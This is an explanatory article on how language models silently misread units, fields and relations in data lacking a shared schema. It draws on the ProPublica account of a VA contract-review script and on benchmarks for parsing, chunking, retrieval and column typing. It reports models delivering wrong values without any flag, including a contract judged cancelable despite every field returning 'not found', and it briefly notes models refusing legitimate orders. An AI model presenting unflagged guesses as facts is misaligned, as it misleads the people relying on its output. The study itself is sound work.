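# Silent misreading when language models interpret data with no shared schema

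## Data without a shared schema and what counts as a silent misreading

People who receive a data file from another organisation have to work out what its labels and numbers stand for. A written description sometimes comes with the file, but often it is missing or leaves out the part that matters. Database researchers call the resulting conflicts of meaning semantic heterogeneity and have studied them since the 1980s. Traditionally, a specialist studies both sources and writes rules that translate one into the other, which is slow. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can also interpret tables and write code) can skip this work by inferring the meaning from the file itself. A wrong inference usually produces output that looks the same as the output from a correct one. A *silent misreading* is a wrong interpretation of a field, unit or relation that the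 model delivers without any warning or question.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contract review in 2025 is a well-documented case of wrong values that looked like ordinary ones. A presidential order of February 2025 gave the department 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script on his second day that passed the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model. The model extracted basic facts such as the total value, then judged from the same text whether the VA could do without the contract. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged, and reported in June 2025 that the model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each (about 1,100, according to a companion piece on the model's prompts), when some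 were worth as little as $35,000.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* gives two reasons the model got contract values wrong. Some of the texts it read were outdated versions of a contract, with misleadingly large amounts, and in other cases it picked an irrelevant number off the page. Lavingia's prompt, which the article reproduces, left plenty of room for such errors. It lists "Total Contract Value (in USD)" next to two other dollar amounts, the value for the fiscal year and the remaining obligations, and defines none of the three. A contract with one base year and two optional years, for example, has at least two defensible totals. Public databases already held the correct figures.

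The source of the 34 million is unconfirmed, but a plausible one is the federal small business size standard, the most a firm may take in per year and still count as small. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *J066--3500xL Genetic Analyzer and 7500 FAST PCR System Annual Maintenance Services* (2024), a request for quotes on servicing laboratory machines, gives a "small business size standard of $34.0 Million" in its opening paragraph, while the price table much further down is blank. eCFR's *What size standards has SBA identified by North American Industry Classification System*, the federal table of these ceilings, lists the same figure for custom programming, computer systems design, temporary staffing and nursing homes. If the contracts also had such lines near the top, a model extracting a dollar amount would have encountered that figure repeatedly. This is an inference from a solicitation,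 which is not a signed contract.

Lavingia acknowledged the errors and told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected them. He also said that no contract ended without human review, and the VA's press secretary described multiple reviews by employees. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts from the list that the VA had since cancelled. That doesn't show that a wrong value caused any cancellation, since the script's criteria were mostly about closeness to patient care.

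Lavingia had given the model a way to signal doubt by instructing it to write "Not found" where it couldn't find something, and sometimes it did. ProPublica reports that for one contract, which covered the upkeep of ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the model returned "not found" in every field and still classed the contract as cancelable. For the 1,100 contracts, it returned a dollar amount. Outsiders could compare those amounts with the contracts only because a source had given the reporters the code and some of its results, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025).

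### Agreeing on a format and agreeing on meaning

An invented example is enough to fix the basic terms. A supplier sends a customer a file with this row in it:

| order_id | cust | date | amt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 208 | 03/04/2025 | 1,250 |

Each column is a *field*, a named slot for values, and so is each key in a JSON message (JSON is a common text format for exchanging data). A *schema* describes a dataset's fields, their types and the links between its tables. Each link is called a *relation*. For example, `cust` 208 presumably points to row 208 of some customer table, unless each branch numbers its own customers. *Context* means the assumptions a reader needs to interpret a value, such as its unit, currency, date format and *scale factor* (the number to multiply a printed figure by). Without context, the row could record an order of 1,250 euros on 3 April or 1.25 million dollars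 on 4 March.

A schema may exist without specifying how to interpret the data. If it lists `amt` as a number, it only rules out text in that column. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) uses the standard names for the two levels of agreement. *Syntactic interoperability* requires both sides to use the same data formats and communication protocols. *Semantic interoperability* requires them to interpret the data in the same way.

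Software can test the first kind of agreement on its own, because a file either parses or it doesn't. A failure of the second kind produces no parsing error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a clinical example in which a model is asked to select patients by diagnosis date but uses visit dates instead. The query still runs, because both fields exist and hold dates.

A valid format can hide a misreading. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to turn pizza orders in ordinary English into structured records. With JSON as the output format, the larger model got 81.6% of the orders right, refused 3.2%, and produced output that failed to parse for 0.3%. The remaining 14.9% were valid JSON for an order the customer had not placed. Software that forces a model to emit only valid JSON could have removed the parsing failures, but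 not these errors.

### The claim that models can connect any two services

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Marro and Torr argue that language models remove the old obstacles to data exchange. They call the result *universal interoperability*, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data and call each other's functions through adapters that an AI system supplies, even if neither service offers an interface for programs.

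Their argument rests on translation and access. Given two schemas, a model can work out which fields mean the same thing (*schema matching*) and write the code that converts one form into the other. The conversion rule is called a *schema mapping*. Integration work that used to take weeks then takes a few prompts. Models can also use a service that refuses to open an interface for programs, because they can operate its website. On WebArena, a test of tasks on web pages, models' success rates rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, against 78.24% for people. As a result, services no longer benefit from staying closed, customers can move their data, and dominant platforms lose some of their power over customers.

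The access leg is the better supported of the two. WebArena measures whether an agent (a model that acts through tools or web pages) completes a task, and that is poor evidence on whether it will put one company's `amt` into the right field of another company's system. Marro and Torr are aware of the gap. Without proper safeguards, they warn, agents can hallucinate mappings or omit critical fields, "leading to silent data corruption". A small change in a service's response format can also break an integration in ways that are hard to see. They regard all this as engineering and governance work, and they conclude that universal interoperability is worth pursuing. Among their remedies are plain-text notes in which a service explains its unwritten rules, and an address where an agent can ask what a field means. (To the rival view, that reliable exchange needs shared formal vocabularies, they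 reply that standards arrive slowly and take rare expertise.)

Much of the saving comes from doing without the engineer who used to write the adapter, but that engineer was also likely to call the supplier and ask whether `amt` was in thousands. The remedies only partly solve this problem. Marro and Torr cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that people who merely monitor an automated process become worse at stepping in when it fails. Marro and Torr also count reuse of an adapter as an advantage, but a wrong mapping in a reused adapter affects every record it processes.

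### Four outcomes and three rates

To say how often this happens, one has to record two things about each reading: whether it was right, and whether the model flagged it. A *flag* is any signal from the model that an interpretation is uncertain, such as a stated assumption ("amounts taken to be in thousands of dollars"), a question or a refusal. Suppose a model interprets 1,000 fields, with these invented results:

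| | No flag | Flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reading | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong reading | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The silent misreadings are the 70. Three different quantities describe the model's behaviour:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings that are wrong and unflagged | 70 / 1,000 | 7% |
| Share of wrong readings that go unflagged | 70 / 100 | 70% |
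| Share of right readings flagged needlessly | 45 / 900 | 5% |

The first rate equals the overall error rate times the second (10% × 70% = 7%), so the two can move in opposite directions. A better model might misread only 20 fields in 1,000 and flag just 2 of those. Its first rate would fall to 1.8% while its second would rise to 90%. The first rate matters to someone who loads the output straight into an accounting system, and Ahmed and colleagues treat it as the one to minimise in deployment because those errors reach the customer. Someone who plans to review only the flagged items needs the second. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a figure of this second kind in *Fail Loudly*. They audited 580 failed runs of a data-analysis agent and found that 405 (69.8%) had delivered normal-looking results.

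The third rate is needed because a model that attached a warning to every reading would score zero on the other two and still be useless, since its warnings would carry no information. Needless flags can also harm users. The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to refuse anything that was not purely an order rejected between 2.1% and 10.1% of real orders, depending on model and format, mostly because people had phrased them politely or told a story first. Refusals don't fit neatly into the table because they contain no reading to grade, but a refusal can be counted as needless if the data and the request settled the answer.

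*Precision* and *recall* are the usual scores for a model's proposals. Precision is the share of proposed answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the model proposed. If a model proposes 8 matching pairs of fields, 6 of them correct, and 10 true pairs exist, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Flags can be scored the same way if each flag is treated as a proposal that the reading is wrong. In the table above, 30 of the 75 flags fall on wrong readings (precision 40%), and 30 of the 100 wrong readings carry a flag (recall 30%, the complement of the 70% that carry none). At these values, the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a reading is right, because 70 of the 925 unflagged readings are wrong, about 7.6%, compared with 10% of all readings.

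Identifying a misreading requires knowing the right reading, which is less certain than it seems. BIRD and Spider, two standard test sets for turning questions into database queries, accept only one interpretation of each question, even when the wording allows several. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) reports that four models got 49–74% of BIRD questions right as worded, and 96–100% when they received an exact description of the expected query. Some of that gap comes from which output columns the test expects and from run-to-run variation, but a good part of the scored errors may be reasonable interpretations that the test's author didn't choose.

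The opposite case is a lucky guess. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of vague financial queries, uses the term "silent reading" for an answer that picks one interpretation of a vague question without stating which. If that interpretation happens to be what the user meant, the answer counts as right and unflagged in the table above, just like a reading for which the model had good evidence. The three rates measure outcomes on a given set of data, so a model can have excellent rates by guessing well on familiar files.

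### Misreading, invention and arithmetic

Other kinds of error can look just as normal. If a note elsewhere gives the amounts in the supplier's file in thousands of dollars, the order is worth 1.25 million dollars. A model that reports 1,250 dollars has misread the scale. A model that reports 1.4 million dollars, a figure with no basis in the file, has invented content. A model that correctly takes the amounts to be in thousands but reports 12.5 million dollars has made an arithmetic error.

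Invented figures, arithmetic slips and misreadings need different checks. Searching the source for the reported figure exposes many inventions, and redoing the calculation exposes a slip. A misreading can pass both checks because the figure is in the file and the arithmetic is correct.

In a fourth kind, the interpretation is correct but the execution does not follow it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes a model whose explanation excludes trial accounts but whose query includes them.

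Published figures rarely make these distinctions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of agents, counts an action as hallucinated if it results from fabricated or misperceived information, so it groups inventions with misreadings and separates both from actions that are merely wrong. Yan and colleagues sort silent errors into five groups: the agent selected the wrong data, transformed it wrongly, miscalculated, delivered the wrong kind of output, or used data that it had made up or could not support. These groups separate invention and arithmetic fairly well, but misreadings have no category of their own. Choosing the wrong field would presumably count as a selection error, and misjudging how two tables relate as a transformation error. Their 69.8% therefore covers much besides misreading.

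The VA values are hard to classify for the same reason. ProPublica writes both that the model hallucinated the size of contracts and that it frequently misread them. The model misread a real number if the 34 million was a size standard on the first page, and made one up if no such number was there. Searching the first 10,000 characters of those 1,100 contracts for the figure would show which happened.

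## What is lost when a file is turned into text for the model

A language model takes in text as one long sequence, so a spreadsheet, web page or PDF has to go through some preparation first. Software extracts the words and numbers, writes each table out row by row, cuts long documents into pieces, and selects the pieces that seem relevant to the user's question. On the original page, much of the meaning is in the layout. A note above a table gives the unit, a wide heading covers several columns, and a decimal point separates 11.00 from 1,100. Each of these clues can disappear before the model sees anything. (The VA script, which passed on only the start of each contract, is an extreme case.)

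The most detailed measurements of this loss come from a single document, the *Gujarat Finance Accounts 2024–25, Volume I*, the audited annual accounts of an Indian state. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) measured what survived each stage. The volume has 780 pages, and table rows make up 86.8% of its lines. Most of its unit notes specify lakh (100,000 rupees) and some specify crore (10 million rupees), so a reader who mistakes one for the other is off by a factor of 100.

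### Converting the document

A PDF mostly records which characters go where on the page. A converter has to work out from those positions which characters form a cell, a row and a column. Tamang and colleagues tried four converters on the Gujarat volume. CloudConvert put up to 30 printed rows into one cell. MarkItDown separated row labels from their figures, and no later step can work out which label a stray figure belonged to. Docling ran out of memory before finishing. The team chose PyMuPDF4LLM because it kept labels and figures together. The three converters that finished all recovered about the same 15,940 distinct numbers, so counting the numbers would not have shown which conversions were usable.

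The chosen converter had faults too. One statement in the volume lists loans with printed interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent. After conversion, the end of those rows looked like this:

| Line of converted text | Neighbouring column | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16458 | 500.00 | 1100 |
| 16459 | 471.50 | . |
| 16460 | 500.00 | 1000 |
| 16461 | 500.00 | . |

When the PDF was converted to text, the decimal points moved into the cells below, so a model that faithfully copies the first cell reports an interest rate of 1,100 per cent. That figure might make a reader suspicious, but the same fault turned a deficit of 26,837.65 crore rupees into 2683765, which only someone with a sense of the state's finances would question. Searching the converted text exposes many figures that a model has invented, but it would confirm these two errors because the wrong figures appear there, so someone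 has to check them against the PDF.

In the Gujarat volume, conversion damaged 381 rows with numbers (3.0%), but only 11 rows (0.09%) contain a figure of the wrong magnitude. Almost all the detached decimal points are in two statements, so a question about either one is far more likely to hit a bad figure than the average suggests. Conversion damage is also easy to blame on the wrong component. In an earlier informal test, evaluators marked a system as having failed on the loan statement, although it had found the right lines and read them correctly.

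These counts describe one converter on one PDF. For a wider comparison, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, ran 44 configurations of document parsers (software that turns pages into text and tables) and vision models on 4,317 pages. They first ranked possible errors by their effect on someone who uses the output. A critical error can mislead that person and must cost at least 10 points out of 100. A major error leaves a visible gap and must cost at least 5. Several of the errors on their list remove or change a clue to meaning:

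| Error in a table | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands and decimal separators swapped | 48,215 becomes 48.215 | Critical |
| Decimal point inserted | 35 becomes 3.5 | Critical |
| Wrong year in a column header | 2023 becomes 2022 | Critical |
| Units dropped | 450 W becomes 450 | Major |
| Title row lost, along with its unit | "USD thousands" disappears | Major |
| Merged cell loses its span | A heading over two columns covers only one | Major |

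The ranking is a judgement, and its treatment of units is debatable. An empty Units column is easy to notice, but a table that has lost its title row can look complete. If that row said "USD thousands", every amount in the table is now off by a factor of 1,000. If a model then reads the table and assumes a unit, this "major" error could do more harm than one misplaced decimal point.

Doulcet and colleagues planted these errors in correct transcriptions to test whether their scoring software would penalize them enough. An early version treated an inserted decimal point as a change of wording, and it took off the required 10 points in only 56% of the 45 tables tested. A revised version did so in 98%. These percentages describe the scoring software, not how often real parsers drop a unit or swap a separator.

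For real parsers, the benchmark reports only combined error totals for text, formatting, tables, charts and forms. Claude Opus 5.5 made an average of 0.75 critical and 1.45 major errors per page. GPT-5.6 Terra, at a low reasoning setting, made 2.28 and 3.84. The top-ranked system, LlamaParse Agentic Plus, made 0.63 and 1.85, but it is a product of LlamaIndex, where the benchmark's creators work. Meaning may be most at risk in tables with complex headers, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84.5, compared with 96.2 on the general set of tables.

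### Writing a table as lines of text

Once the converter has found the cells, it has to write them down in some text format. HTML, the language of web pages, can record that a heading spans two columns. Markdown, a simpler format that separates cells with vertical bars, cannot. Suppose a supplier's report has the heading "2025" centred over two quarters and "2026" over the next two. In Markdown, each year stays in the first of its two columns and leaves the other blank (the figures are invented):

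| | 2025 | | 2026 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Q1 | Q2 | Q1 | Q2 |
| Lyon | 310 | 295 | 340 | 325 |

The figure 295 now has a blank where its year should be. Most readers will guess the year correctly from the pattern. If the software also skips the blank cell between the years, "2026" moves above the second quarter of 2025, and the guess will probably be wrong.

How much the choice of format matters depends on the model. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, put the same 700 questions to models with the tables written in HTML, in Markdown and in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They also showed vision models pictures of the tables. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, answered 51.1% correctly from HTML, 48.4% from LaTeX and 46.6% from Markdown. GPT-5.2 stayed between 57.3% and 58.0% across the three text formats, and Gemini 3 Flash between 65.0% and 65.7%. For those two models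 the format hardly made a difference. (Their overall scores look low partly because half of the questions are ones that these same two models had tended to get wrong from pictures.)

Pictures preserve the layout, but in these tests they brought no clear benefit to the strongest models. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same from pictures as from text, and GPT-5.2 scored one to three points lower. Models also struggled to read rows from pictures. When Ahsan and colleagues asked for the contents of a column by its number, GPT-5.2 was right in more than 93% of cases. When they asked for a row, it was right in at most 5.1%, and no model in the main comparison exceeded 12%. Scoring each value separately raised the results for rows somewhat, which suggests that some answers were incomplete or shifted rather than entirely wrong.

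Some of the apparent errors in TABVERSE come from an unstated convention about whether the header counts as a row. One task asks for the first cell of a table, and the models often gave the header's first cell, which is a defensible answer. When the instructions specified that the header row does not count, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 83.8 percentage points higher and Gemini 3 Flash's was 94.8 points higher. The same ambiguity arises whenever one program refers to "row 1" of another program's table.

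All of this concerns tables in good condition. Ahsan and colleagues used single tables, converted them cleanly, and kept only questions that the table alone could answer, so no answer depended on a unit given on a previous page.

### Cutting the text into chunks

Giving a model all of a long document for every question is often impractical. A common solution is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software cuts the text into pieces called *chunks*, searches them for each question and gives the model only the best matches. The software usually cuts the text before anyone asks a question.

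In the Gujarat volume, a figure takes its unit from the nearest note above it, such as "(Rs. in lakh)". That note is a median of 13 lines up. For a tenth of the rows it is more than 26 lines up, and the greatest distance is 143 lines. A short chunk can therefore easily contain the figure and miss the note. Tamang and colleagues counted how many chunks with numbers in them contained no unit and how many contained no financial year. They compared plain cutting at a fixed size with a method that carries headers forward:

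| Chunk size in characters | No unit, plain cutting | No unit, headers carried | No year, plain cutting | No year, headers carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 14.7% | 73.8% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 27.2% |

Small chunks, which engineers often prefer because they make search more precise, do the worst. A simple remedy for units is to have the software look back up to 200 lines at each cut for the latest unit note and year heading, and copy both to the top of the new chunk. Repeating the first rows of the current table did not work because the unit note is usually above the table.

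Even the low figures for missing units may be somewhat too low, because a chunk passes the count if any line in it declares a unit. Suppose a plain cut produces a chunk with the end of a table in crore followed by the start of a table in lakh. The chunk passes because it contains "(Rs. in lakh)", but its first figures have lost their unit. A model that applies the only unit in the chunk to those figures will make them 100 times too small.

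Carrying headers forward leaves 27% to 30% of chunks without a year, whatever the chunk size. Tamang and colleagues attribute this to long tables that state the year once and then run for many pages. They argue that no way of cutting the text in advance can fix it, but the evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. The software already fetches unit notes from outside the chunk, so in principle it could fetch a year from further back. It stops searching after 200 lines and recognises only headings that match certain patterns. A longer search or a better pattern might lower the figure, but nobody has yet tried either on this document.

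### Retrieving the right chunks

The next step is to pick chunks for a given question. The usual method, *dense retrieval*, converts the question and each chunk into lists of numbers that represent their content, then takes the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. This method works poorly on financial tables. The Gujarat volume contains 58,791 numbers, only 15,960 of them distinct, in rows that look much alike. An older method, BM25, ranks chunks by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words. Tamang and colleagues propose a third approach, READ, in which the model can search the whole document for words, look at an outline and open any lines, so it can scroll up from a number until it finds the unit.

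With Gemini 2.5 Pro answering 51 questions about the volume, READ got 58.8% right, BM25 51.0%, and dense retrieval 15.7% with eight chunks per question. Dense retrieval did best with sixteen chunks, at 35.3%. A version of the agent that could search repeatedly, but only by dense retrieval, got 27.5%, so repeated searching was not enough to close the gap.

READ's lead over BM25, a plain keyword search, could easily be chance. Of the 22 questions that only one of them answered correctly, READ got 13 and BM25 got 9, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 1.00 after correction for multiple comparisons). With 51 questions, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. BM25 also cost about a third as much per question. For this document, the results favour searching by words over dense retrieval, but they don't show whether an agent adds anything.

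These results also reveal little about misread units. The chunk-based methods in this comparison all used the version with headers carried forward, in which nearly every chunk has a unit, so the gap between methods mostly reflects whether the right rows reached the model. The study did not ask the same questions with and without the carried headers, which would be needed to measure how often a missing unit leads to a wrong answer. Many of the failures were also not silent. With dense retrieval, the model declined 11 questions that the document could answer. One was about the difference between the fiscal deficit and the revenue surplus, two figures 47 lines apart. The model had received only the surplus, and it reported that the deficit was missing. However, of the five questions that had no answer in the document, the model still answered four with dense retrieval and two each with READ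 and BM25.

The study used only one document, one converter and one model, so its evidence is limited. The team that built READ also wrote the questions, and it added more after a first set of 25 showed no significant difference between any two systems. The added questions covered real gaps, such as the later pages of the volume, but the team acknowledges that it knew chunk-based search was weak in those areas. Dense retrieval's score dropped from 24.0% to 15.7% as the set grew. The counts of missing units and years are the more reliable part of the study because they do not depend on the choice of questions.

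### Values that reach the model and still go wrong

A model can be given a whole table, headers included, and still use the wrong value. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, call this a *data referencing error* and distinguish two forms. In an incorrect citation, the response gives a value or label that does not match the table, for example because the model took it from the neighbouring column. In an omission, the response leaves out data needed to answer the question, as when one model went through a table row by row and skipped only the row for 23 October.

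They gave nine models questions about tables and had a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, look for such errors in each response. The judge received the correct answer as an aid, because without it the response under review sometimes led it astray. A manual check found 92.67% of its verdicts correct. The share of responses with at least one error varied widely on WikiTableQuestions, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables:

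| Model | Responses with a data referencing error |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% |

The figure for gpt-oss-20b is below the judge's error rate of about 7%, so it is only a rough estimate. The rate also varies with subject matter, and Qwen3-8B's rose to 33.6% on FinQA, a set of questions about company finances. All nine models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Since the rate falls with size within the Qwen3 family, current leading models probably do better, but the study did not test any.

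A model can use a wrong value in its reasoning and still answer correctly, as Qwen3-8B did in 46.9% of its responses with such an error on WikiTableQuestions. About 7.5% of all its responses had both a referencing error and a wrong answer, which is roughly a third of its wrong answers. These figures are not rates of silent misreading, because Yang and colleagues did not record whether a response expressed any doubt, and their definition of incorrect citation includes values that the model made up.

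The table's format had a modest effect. Qwen3-8B's error rate was 14.0% with JSON, 14.3% with Markdown and 17.5% with CSV (comma-separated values). Telling the model not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything lowered the rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%.

Trying again was more effective. When the judge found an error in part of a response, the system discarded that part and had the model rewrite it, up to eight times. This raised the accuracy of one weaker model, Distill-Qwen-7B, from 54.8% to 66.7% on TableBench. The model had been able to read those additional tables correctly but had made mistakes on its first attempt. But that judge knew the right answers, which aren't available for a new file. A small judge that Yang and colleagues trained to work without the answers cut Qwen3-8B's error rate on WikiTableQuestions from 14.0% to 10.1%, so most of the errors remained.

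## How a model decides what a field means

Even when a table reaches the model intact, the model has to work out what each column represents. This is called the column's *semantic type*, such as invoice date or net price, as opposed to its storage type, such as text or number. Researchers test this with *semantic type annotation*, in which a model picks a label for each column from a fixed list. They usually score it by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). For example, 75% precision and 60% recall give an F1 of 0.67.

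### The clues and how they combine

*Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026) includes an example column called `CURRENT_BAL_AMT`. The name is probably short for "current balance amount", and a sample value like 310.25 would fit a sum of money. The table is called "Customer Account" and has another column called `DISCOUNT_PCT_APPLIC`, so the balance is more likely a customer's than a warehouse's. Documentation could confirm all this and add details the other clues can't, such as whether the balance includes pending payments.

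A language model has no fixed rule for weighing these clues. It takes in names, values and documentation as one text and produces the label that its training makes most likely. As *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out, models can often resolve abbreviations and synonyms that defeat software based on spelling, because their training included many public tables and manuals. Researchers test which clues matter most by removing one kind at a time and measuring how far the score drops.

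Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, did this with public sports tables and with 100 tables from the system of a company that runs SAP, a widely used business software. The model saw three rows of each table and a list of possible types. GPT-4o's F1 scores show what the names and the neighbouring columns contribute:

| What GPT-4o saw | Sports tables | SAP tables |
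|---|---|---|
| Names and values, all columns together | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Names and values, each column alone | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Values only, all columns together | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Values only, each column alone | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In the sports tables, neighbouring columns can help a lot when column names are missing. A column of small whole numbers could mean many things, but next to columns of teams and dates it may be recognisable as goals scored. When names are present, the neighbours help much less. On the SAP tables they lowered the score, because the model had to label all the columns in one answer and, with a median of 46 columns per table, sometimes returned the wrong number of labels.

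Values had little influence once a name was available. When Bodensohn and colleagues blanked out every cell of the SAP tables and left the names, accuracy hardly changed. In the extended version of their report, showing GPT-4o 20 rows instead of three raised its score only from 0.24 to 0.26. They also rewrote the values in the sports tables to look like business data, for instance replacing people's names with ID numbers. This lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.57 to 0.17 without column names, but only from 0.91 to 0.90 with them.

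Relying on names is sensible when they are accurate, since values alone are often weak evidence. Bodensohn and colleagues note that whole-number keys pointing to other tables are almost impossible to label even from hundreds of examples. *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 28,136 questions about tables, includes a task in which a table's headers are removed and shuffled, and the model must put them back. GPT-5-Chat scored 0.70, even though it was given all the correct names. However, a model that mostly follows the name is unlikely to detect when the values contradict it.

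### Names that are hard to read

Database designers abbreviate names partly because many systems limit name length. *NameGuess* (2023) gives the examples `D_ID` for "Department ID" and `E_NAME` for "Employee Name". In a different table, `D_ID` could mean "Driver ID" or "Device ID". People struggle with such names too. *Columbo* (2025) reports that human participants in the *NameGuess* test gave the exact expansion expected for only 43.4% of the names, although exact matching also rejects answers that mean the same thing.

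*Columbo* also quotes figures showing that abbreviated names reduced accuracy by 10.54% in writing database queries, by 40.5% in detecting relations between columns from the schema, and by 3.83% in answering questions about a table. A plausible reason for the differences is that a model answering questions about a table is given its contents, while one working from the schema has little besides the names.

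The most careful measurement of readability is by Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*. They collected nine real databases, on subjects from wildlife counts to vehicle safety, and wrote 503 questions with a correct query for each. They then prepared versions of every database with table and column names at three levels of readability:

| Level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Full words or common acronyms | `ModelYear`, `service_name` |
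| Low | Abbreviations that an outsider can usually work out | `AccountChk`, `UsrQuery` |
| Least | An outsider needs the documentation | `AdCtTxIRWT`, `COGM_Act` |

The structure and the data stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the names. Luoma and Kumar measured recall, the share of the tables and columns in the correct query that also appeared in the model's query. Every model's recall fell by about 20% when names went from either of the more readable levels to the least readable one. It fell much less when names went from regular to low, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were less sensitive to that change than the older and smaller models.

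Readability explains only part of the errors. The correlation between the share of least readable names in a query and the query's recall ranged from −0.16 for Gemini 1.5 to −0.28 for a version of Code Llama, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The models saw only names and storage types, with no sample values. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

Bodensohn and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave the sports tables SAP-style names. SAP's column names are mostly four- or five-letter abbreviations of German terms, such as `KUNNR` (customer number), from *Kundennummer*. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.55 to 0.25. Making the tables as wide as SAP's lowered GPT-4o's score more, to 0.60.

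*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had a list of business terms with descriptions but had to guess the names of the actual tables and columns, which were hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 76.8% of the tasks when the databases kept their original names, and 22.2% when those names were replaced with meaningless codes such as `c_06e4c`. The drop shows how much a model can fill in from naming habits or from having memorised these public databases, neither of which it can rely on with an unfamiliar company's file. Because the names were hidden, the result doesn't measure how well a model interprets coded names that it can see.

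Models can also misread codes in the cells. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) describes a table of molecules whose `label` column contains plus and minus signs. Asked about carcinogenic compounds, the model queried for the molecules marked with a minus. When the column was called `carcinogenic_flag`, it correctly chose the plus.

### Readable names that mislead

*Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance* (2024) notes that a column called `date` might hold transaction dates or birth dates. Describing it only as "date" would be correct but nearly useless. Business terms such as "revenue" and "active users" are ambiguous because companies calculate them differently. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, still lists both inconsistent names and undefined business terms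 among the causes of failure.

Some field names are correct but leave out a rule for using the values. Suppose a stock table has one row per product per day and a column named `on_hand`. Adding up that column for one product over a week counts the same boxes seven times. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) gives such daily snapshots as an example of a convention that the schema does not reveal.

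A column can also hold more than one kind of value, such as phone numbers in most rows and email addresses in the rest. The tests of *StraTyper* (2026), a system that discovers semantic types, count a label as correct if it accurately describes some of the column's values. That rule is reasonable for cataloguing data but too lenient for converting it, since a program that treats the whole column as phone numbers will mishandle every email address.

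In the worst case, the field's name is false. Bodensohn and colleagues report that SAP customers sometimes "misuse" a standard field for their own purposes. A company that no longer sends faxes might keep delivery instructions in the fax number field, which a glance at the values would reveal. But if the company stored a second discount in a field called `freight`, nothing in the column would look wrong, because the values would be ordinary amounts of money.

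The evidence on how models handle false names is mostly indirect. Luoma and Kumar assume that every name, however cryptic, describes its contents. *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data-analysis models, deliberately changes headers, but only to strict synonyms. It excludes any pair of names that could naturally appear as separate columns in one table, such as "supplier" and "service provider". This tests whether a model handles new wording, so a model that always interprets a field by its name should pass.

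A direct test would put a false header over values that clearly contradict it, such as "postcode" over a column of dates. Swapping the headers of two similar price columns would prove little, because nobody could do better than follow the names. The SAP scores changed little when the values were removed, so a model like GPT-4o would probably miss many contradictions less obvious than a date under "postcode". This is an inference, because missing values and contradictory values are different kinds of evidence.

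### Two readings that fit every value

Sometimes the data cannot settle the question. Suppose a supplier sends this price list for an order (an invented example), and sales tax in its country is 20%:

| item | qty | price | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | 10 | 12.00 | 120.00 |
| B02 | 4 | 30.00 | 120.00 |
| C40 | 5 | 54.00 | 270.00 |

The column `price` could hold prices before tax or prices that include it. The totals add up to 510.00, and the two readings lead to different bills:

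| | Prices exclude tax | Prices include tax |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the goods | 510.00 | 425.00 |
| Tax | 102.00 | 85.00 |
| Amount to pay | 612.00 | 510.00 |

In every row, quantity times price equals total whether or not the amounts include tax, because including it multiplies both the price and the total by 1.2. More rows like these would not show which reading is right. The prices are also round numbers either way, since removing the tax from 12.00, 30.00 and 54.00 leaves 10.00, 25.00 and 45.00. Real files sometimes contain a hint, such as prices ending in .99, which are typical of shops that include tax, but this file has none.

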